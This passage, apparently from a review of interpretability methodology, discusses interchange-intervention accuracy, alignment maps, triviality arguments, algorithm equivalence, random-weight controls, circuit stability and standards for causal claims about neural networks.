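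The result for random weights goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model has learned no procedure for completing these sentences, so a perfect IIA can't be evidence that it runs the candidate algorithm. Training the map must have supplied the procedure.

A map trained on one set of names had a low IIA when tested on another, so it had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the giver. The IIA of linear maps, which include rotations, roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself.

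The team also returned to the task of judging, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the natural candidate, which checks each pair separately, fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones. With more powerful maps, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so the difference between layers disappeared. In a network with random weights, the candidate's IIA was over 80%.

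For one candidate, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their learned maps weren't powerful enough in this case, because the activations did seem to contain the object's identity. In practice, a candidate can still fail with a flexible map, but the failure may reflect the limits of the map rather than a problem with the algorithm.

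### An older argument about physical systems

Philosophers encountered a similar problem decades earlier. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 about what it means for a physical object to run a program. A simple answer is that an object runs a program if its physical states can be paired with the program's states so that they occur in the same order.

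A system shouldn't count as running a program just because we can label its states to match the program's. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A and C, while a rock in the sun goes through four different temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A, the second B and the fourth C, the rock has run the program by that standard. With enough freedom to choose labels, any object that keeps changing runs any program. Philosophers call this a *triviality argument*, because a claim true of everything is uninformative.

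Many philosophers responded by requiring that the object would also have gone through the right states if it had started differently. David Chalmers also required separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the program. The rock meets neither requirement. Interchange interventions impose a similar requirement, since they test what a network would do if one of its intermediate values were different. But the maps in the theorem meet this requirement too, so Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

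They reply that such a network does implement the algorithm, in a minimal sense. The map lets someone control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts and change one variable without disturbing the others. However, they argue that a true claim of this kind may explain very little.

They illustrate this with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. One circuit checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another checks only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never checks the second pair, but one can work out whether that pair matches by comparing the two values the circuit computes. A suitable map can therefore make the second circuit look like the first. But setting the missing variable means replacing some of the circuit's functions, which is much more than changing a stored value. Many people would say that the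 second circuit doesn't really check each pair.

Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't observed. Suppose we explain a child's success at the task with shapes and faces by saying that the child checks each pair separately. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. This prediction is reasonable only if new objects lead to the same internal states as the old ones, and a map designed around the old examples gives no reason to expect that.

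The low IIA on new names is good evidence for this view. Geiger and colleagues instead emphasise that the required maps were hard to learn, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks failed. They did fail for the candidate based on the first object's identity, but the learned maps succeeded for the other candidates in the same task and for the sentences about Juana and Kristi.

The reply explains why a perfect IIA means little when the map is arbitrary, but it doesn't specify which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to depend on the system, the task and how the system learns.

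### When two programs are the same algorithm

To count how many algorithms fit a network, a researcher also has to decide when two programs are different algorithms. Renaming a variable clearly doesn't create a new algorithm, but replacing a program that sorts a list with one that counts duplicates does. Many cases fall in between. For example, researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms for modular addition.

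Sorting all programs into groups, each containing every way of writing one algorithm, might settle such cases, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2009) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such sorting captures what people mean by an algorithm. The sorting requires an *equivalence relation*, a rule for "same algorithm" that is consistent in certain ways. For example, if program 1 is the same as program 2, and program 2 is the same as program 3, then program 1 must be the same as program 3.

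The two XOR formulas show one way that trouble can arise. A few routine steps of logic turn one into the other:

1. (a or b) and not (a and b)
2. (a or b) and (not a or not b)
3. (a and not a) or (a and not b) or (b and not a) or (b and not b)
4. (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Each step looks like a minor rewriting of the formula, and the last only drops two parts that are never true. If none of the steps changes the algorithm, the first and last formulas must be the same algorithm, even though they have no intermediate values in common. Anyone who thinks they are different algorithms has to identify a step that changes the algorithm and explain why it does.

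In *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* (1998), Gurevich and Huggins responded to computer scientist Leslie Lamport's proof that two different ways of dividing up an algorithm are equivalent. They argued that the right notion of equivalence depends on who is asking. All four XOR formulas are the same for someone who cares only about the output, but the first and last are different for someone who wants to predict the effect of a swap.

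Sun and Toneva made this dependence precise for neural networks. They call two explanations equivalent if they correctly describe the same networks. They proved that this definition works only if one first fixes the level of detail, meaning the set of variables an explanation may contain. Otherwise, any two networks with the same outputs have equivalent explanations.

Different programs can pass the same tests for two reasons. First, any program can be reduced to a single step from input to output, and programs with the same outputs then become identical. Second, a network can run two programs side by side and average their answers. Both programs correctly describe this network, even if one sorts a list and the other counts duplicates.

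Sun and Toneva's method for comparing networks, which told the sorting programs from the counting ones, has three steps:

1. For each of two networks, make variants by changing parts that don't affect the task.
2. Measure how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a network is more similar to its own variants than to the other network. If it usually isn't, treat the two as running the same algorithm.

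They tried this on GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences about John and Mary. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. The method largely reproduced the earlier distinction, although some pairs from different families were unexpectedly similar.

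This is useful evidence that researchers can compare algorithms before they can describe them. Researchers still need judgement, because the level of detail depends on which parts they change to make the variants. The method also compares activations using linear functions, so, like a linear alignment map, it assumes something about how networks store information.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

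Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, several explanations of a network might be acceptable if each helps people predict and control it.

An earlier dispute concerned this point. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping part of the activations can change a network's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. The swap then succeeds, but the explanation misdescribes how the network usually works. Wu, Geiger and others replied, among other things, that such an explanation can still help predict and control the network's behavior.

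Any explanation that lets someone change a model's answers on familiar inputs is good enough for that purpose, but finding the right one matters more for predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For instance, Llama's mistakes on questions about large numbers of months are easier to understand if it calculates an ordinary sum and then converts it than if it moves around a circle of 12.

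Under the pragmatic standard, a researcher who requires correct predictions for new cases can rule out the map that failed on new names. But this requirement can't narrow down the explanations of the XOR network, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the researchers had already used them all.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. A researcher can then no longer choose freely what happens to each mixed list, so the proof by Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply. There is also some evidence that linear maps suit language models, as Geiger and colleagues say nobody has yet found a causal variable in a trained large language model that requires a non-linear map. But they also mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, using the size of a vector to record a symbol's position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could reject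 the correct algorithm for such a network.

Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Simple maps may miss variables that are in the network, but allowing more complex maps risks finding variables that aren't. Researchers who used probes had debated the same trade-off for years without resolving it, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

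Even a good rule for which maps to allow wouldn't guarantee a unique explanation. The XOR experiments used whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing linear maps, and several explanations still passed. Restricting the maps keeps a researcher from being able to match any algorithm to any network, but some networks still have several good matches. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

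A third reply is that such tiny networks may be a poor guide to large ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. In their experiments, more neurons led to more explanations, but more tasks led to fewer. A language model has vastly more neurons and tasks, so these results don't show whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

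Richer tasks should also make accidental matches less likely. A swap in the XOR network has only two possible outcomes, so a wrong candidate will often predict the right one by chance. This should happen less often in a network that adds three numbers, where a swap has many possible outcomes. Wu and colleagues' test of Alpaca, for example, separated two of their four programs from the other two. But Alpaca is too large to search exhaustively, so nobody knows how many untested programs would have scored as well as the best two.

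## Tests that separate rival programs

A high score for one candidate is strong evidence only if its rivals would probably have scored lower. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes this precise. For two candidates A and B and a test result R:

$$\frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(B\mid R)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(R\mid A)}{P(R\mid B)}$$

Suppose candidate A has an IIA above 90%, and this result would occur 95% of the time if the network ran A. If the alignment map is so flexible that the result would also occur 90% of the time if the network ran B, it multiplies the odds in favour of A over B by only 1.06. If the result would occur only 5% of the time under B, the same score multiplies those odds by 19.

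The choice of swaps matters in the same way. Suppose the network that adds a, b and c gets (1, 2, 4) as the base and (3, 5, 6) as the source. The candidate that starts with a + b predicts 3 + 5 + 4 = 12, and the one that starts with b + c predicts 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The predictions agree whenever a and c change by the same amount, so a researcher who used only such pairs would learn nothing about the order of addition. With numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10, about 7% of pairs meet this condition. If the swapped activations hold a + b, the b + c candidate would therefore be right on only about 7% of random pairs.

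A practical way to separate rival programs is to list them first, find an input or intervention on which they disagree, and then try it on the network. New inputs can separate two programs that give different answers to some inputs. If the programs always give the same answers, the researcher has to overwrite an intermediate value in the network.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe such an experiment from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, the two might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but it could have done so without help from the other half. When they silenced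 both halves, the pattern didn't return before the end of the wait. The results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other.

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses.
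3. Distinguish evidence that a part matters from evidence about what it does.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider what to study.

They add that every conclusion depends on the method of measurement. They recommend that researchers who want to show what part of a network does state the operation it supposedly performs and choose interventions for which competing accounts predict different effects. They support these principles with examples but don't test whether following them leads researchers to better explanations.

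### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using data designed to fit two rival rules equally well. *Equal count* accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. *Nested* also requires that no parenthesis closes before it opens.

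| String | Equal count | Nested | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
|(()) | accept | accept | training and new tests |
| (())) | reject | reject | training and new tests |
|)(() | accept | reject | new tests only |

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers and heads, the strength of weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. All were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. They then gave each network 1,000 strings with equal numbers of both symbols in an invalid order, so that the two rules gave different answers on every string.

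Most networks fell into two clusters, one for each rule. But the inputs chosen to separate those two rules also revealed a third cluster, which accepted strings that start with "(" and rejected those that start with ")". These networks didn't use this rule on ordinary strings, where it would have mislabelled half of the invalid ones. They all had a single layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

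### Predicting the rule from attention

The team also tried to predict each network's rule without using the new strings. A string breaks the nested rule if its *depth*, the running count of "(" minus ")", ever becomes negative. The networks gave their answer at an end-of-string marker, so the team examined how attention from this marker varied with depth. They called a head *hierarchical* if it clearly separated positions with negative depth from all others on at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

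Networks with a hierarchical head on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nested rule on the new strings. This held for two-layer and three-layer networks separately, and the heads helped predict which rule a network followed even when its training settings were known.

The obvious conclusion would be that these heads carry out the nested rule. To test this, the researchers replaced all attention patterns with uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight. The effect depended on the type of head:

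- *Negative-depth detectors* always attend more to positions with negative depth. Networks with these heads followed the nested rule less well after the change.
- *Sign-matching heads* attend more to negative positions if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the others if it doesn't. Networks with these heads followed the rule better after the change.

Sign-matching heads were far more common, occurring in about nine in ten of the networks that had hierarchical heads. Their presence predicted that a network would follow the nested rule, but their attention patterns seem to have interfered with it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) showed in theory that even uniform attention is enough for a closely related task, so a network can do without such patterns. However, the intervention changed all the heads at once, so it can't show what any single head contributed.

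Li and colleagues take an *instrumentalist* view, on which a theory needs to predict observations but its parts don't have to correspond to real mechanisms. They compare their method to twin studies, which let researchers learn about genetics without altering genes.

The comparison is reasonable for predicting which rule a network will follow. It is less helpful for finding the network's algorithm, because a candidate that included sign-matching as a step would have predicted the right answers for the wrong reason. The prediction also relied on a correlation across hundreds of similar networks, and nobody has hundreds of copies of a large language model trained in slightly different ways. If the rules give different answers on some available strings, running the network on those strings is simpler and more reliable than inspecting its attention.

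Interventions can mislead too. On ordinary strings, making attention uniform lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. A researcher who had tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that work on familiar inputs but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

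### Severe tests

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends *severe tests*, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. A researcher testing a proposed mechanism should therefore ask how likely the method would be to reveal that the mechanism is absent, if it were absent.

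By this standard, a perfect IIA with an unrestricted alignment map is no evidence, because networks with random weights can reach it. The 1,000 strings with parentheses in the wrong order are a severe test of the claim that a network follows the nested rule, because a network that only counts parentheses would accept them.

Vilas and colleagues also want predictions to be specific. Their example is a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One hypothesis is that the middle MLP layers look up facts about France. If so, some weights in these layers should respond strongly to "France", and the weights they feed into should make facts about France, such as "Paris", more likely. Removing the layers would impair the model's memory for facts under many other mechanisms too, so that result alone would be a much weaker test.

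Predictions for a trained network should at least differ from those for an untrained one, and researchers should check whether another plausible mechanism predicts the same result. They should also try the method on systems whose design they know, such as compiled transformers.

### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to depend on the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many points in the brain without correcting for it that some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues compare this to current practice in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) and propose a control that works for almost any interpretability method:

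1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Apply the same method to each copy, including any training of probes or alignment maps.
4. Count how many copies score at least as high as the trained network.

If k copies do, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

The p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the trained network were no different from the random copies. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

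The first test compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes read from the activations whether a film review is positive. At every layer, the probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probes on the trained BERT beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

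The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The control measures what training added, which is what matters for a claim that the network computes something.

The best control depends on the question. When the researchers probed a small Pythia model for the location of places, they kept its trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This indicates the trained layers add some spatial information, but most of it was already in the embeddings.

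Such a control rules out only the possibility that any network of the same design would have given the same result. It can't distinguish between two algorithms the network might have learned, so researchers also need to test specific rivals.

### Whether the same circuit turns up again

A researcher who starts from a circuit also faces the problem that another search might find a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how often this happens in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. They repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same data and compared pairs of circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that occur in either.

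The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 of them. Changing the search settings sometimes reduced the overlap much more, to as low as 0.07 to 0.09. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. They point out that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, since some of it may come from small samples or approximations in the search.

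*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), a reply, supports this caution. With its new, more accurate way of scoring connections, circuits from different samples overlapped as much as before or more, but the wording of the input still mattered. In tests of how GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, the sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. Training networks to have sparser connections didn't clearly solve the problem.

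Méloux and colleagues found that rewording prompts changed circuits relatively little, with an overlap of 0.80. However, they didn't reword the sentences about verbs. They also compared circuits averaged over many inputs, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences.

A network might use one program for a whole task, or different programs for different wordings of it. Finding a different circuit for each wording doesn't prove that the programs differ, because the circuits could run the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model sizes even though the components that carried it out changed.

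### Matching claims to evidence

Researchers don't always state their *identification assumptions*, meaning what must be true for a test to single out their explanation. For example, a successful swap shows what a part normally does only if the swap doesn't activate a usually dormant pathway.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it. Three others did so partly or with caveats. The remaining two clearly distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were about how such tests can fail.

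Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the figures can't show how common the problem is. They later extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no such section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has one. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions.

A paper without a section on its assumptions can still have good tests. The audit lists the study of Alpaca's price comparisons as having no test that could have refuted its assumptions, yet a reader learns more from that study's comparison of four programs and its control searches than a list of assumptions would provide. Still, Lin and Liu's proposal takes little work to follow. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least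 one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption were false.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that causal inference, the study of what evidence can show about causes, should determine how strong a claim may be. They use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

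- *Association*: certain activations predict whether the model refuses.
- *Intervention*: changing these activations changes how often it refuses the tested prompts.
- *Counterfactual*: for one particular harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse.

None of these shows that the activations are the only mechanism for refusal. To show that, researchers also have to rule out other pathways. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence, often because of words like "encodes" or "the circuit". They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

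Strict standards for counterfactuals may be easier to meet with neural networks than with other subjects. A doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to know which other explanations would have predicted the same result.

In 2025, Neel Nanda and others argued for judging interpretability by its success on practical test tasks instead of by whether it reveals a true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test task but fail at the real goal. So even a researcher with purely practical aims has to consider rival explanations.

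### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

If several candidates pass every available test, it is natural to choose the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, defend simplicity as one of several properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The two conflicting accounts of networks that combine shuffles partly motivated their work. They also favour compact proofs, which take several of these properties into account.

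They want explanations to be *hard to vary*, so that small changes make them worse. An explanation E meets this standard if no small edit improves

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where k(E) is its complexity. If one measures both terms in bits, an extra step that takes 10 bits to describe has to make the data at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. This would exclude an algorithm padded with useless steps, but allow a complication that explains the network much better.

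Which explanation counts as simpler depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They acknowledge that different measures can rank explanations differently. Program length also depends on the language, since a program can be short in Python and long in RASP.

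Simplicity for a person may also differ from simplicity for a network. Weight decay is supposed to favour simple solutions. In the networks trained on parentheses, it favoured the equal-count rule when there were one or three layers and the nested rule when there were two. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the setting.

A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how the simplest explanation can be wrong. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B. It outputs 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node leaves the answers unchanged, so A alone and B alone are the two smallest working circuits. Setting one node to 1 while the input is 0 gives a different picture:

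| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A preference for small circuits rules out the only explanation that predicts every result. It also gives no reason to choose between A and B, which play identical roles. Two interventions can identify the right explanation, but researchers seldom know in advance which interventions to try in a large network.

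Simpler descriptions can also fail on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, then simplified the vectors that determine where one layer attends. With only four dimensions left, the simplified networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified versions often disagreed with them. Another simplification, which made each position attend to a single other position, matched the originals in most tests but did slightly better than they did on strings nested more deeply than those in training. A researcher relying on these simplified versions would have underestimated how well the network generalizes in the first case and overestimated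 it in the second.

Simplicity is useful for deciding which candidates to test first, but it is a poor reason to reject a rival that makes different predictions, since an experiment could settle the question. If no available experiment can separate them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one.
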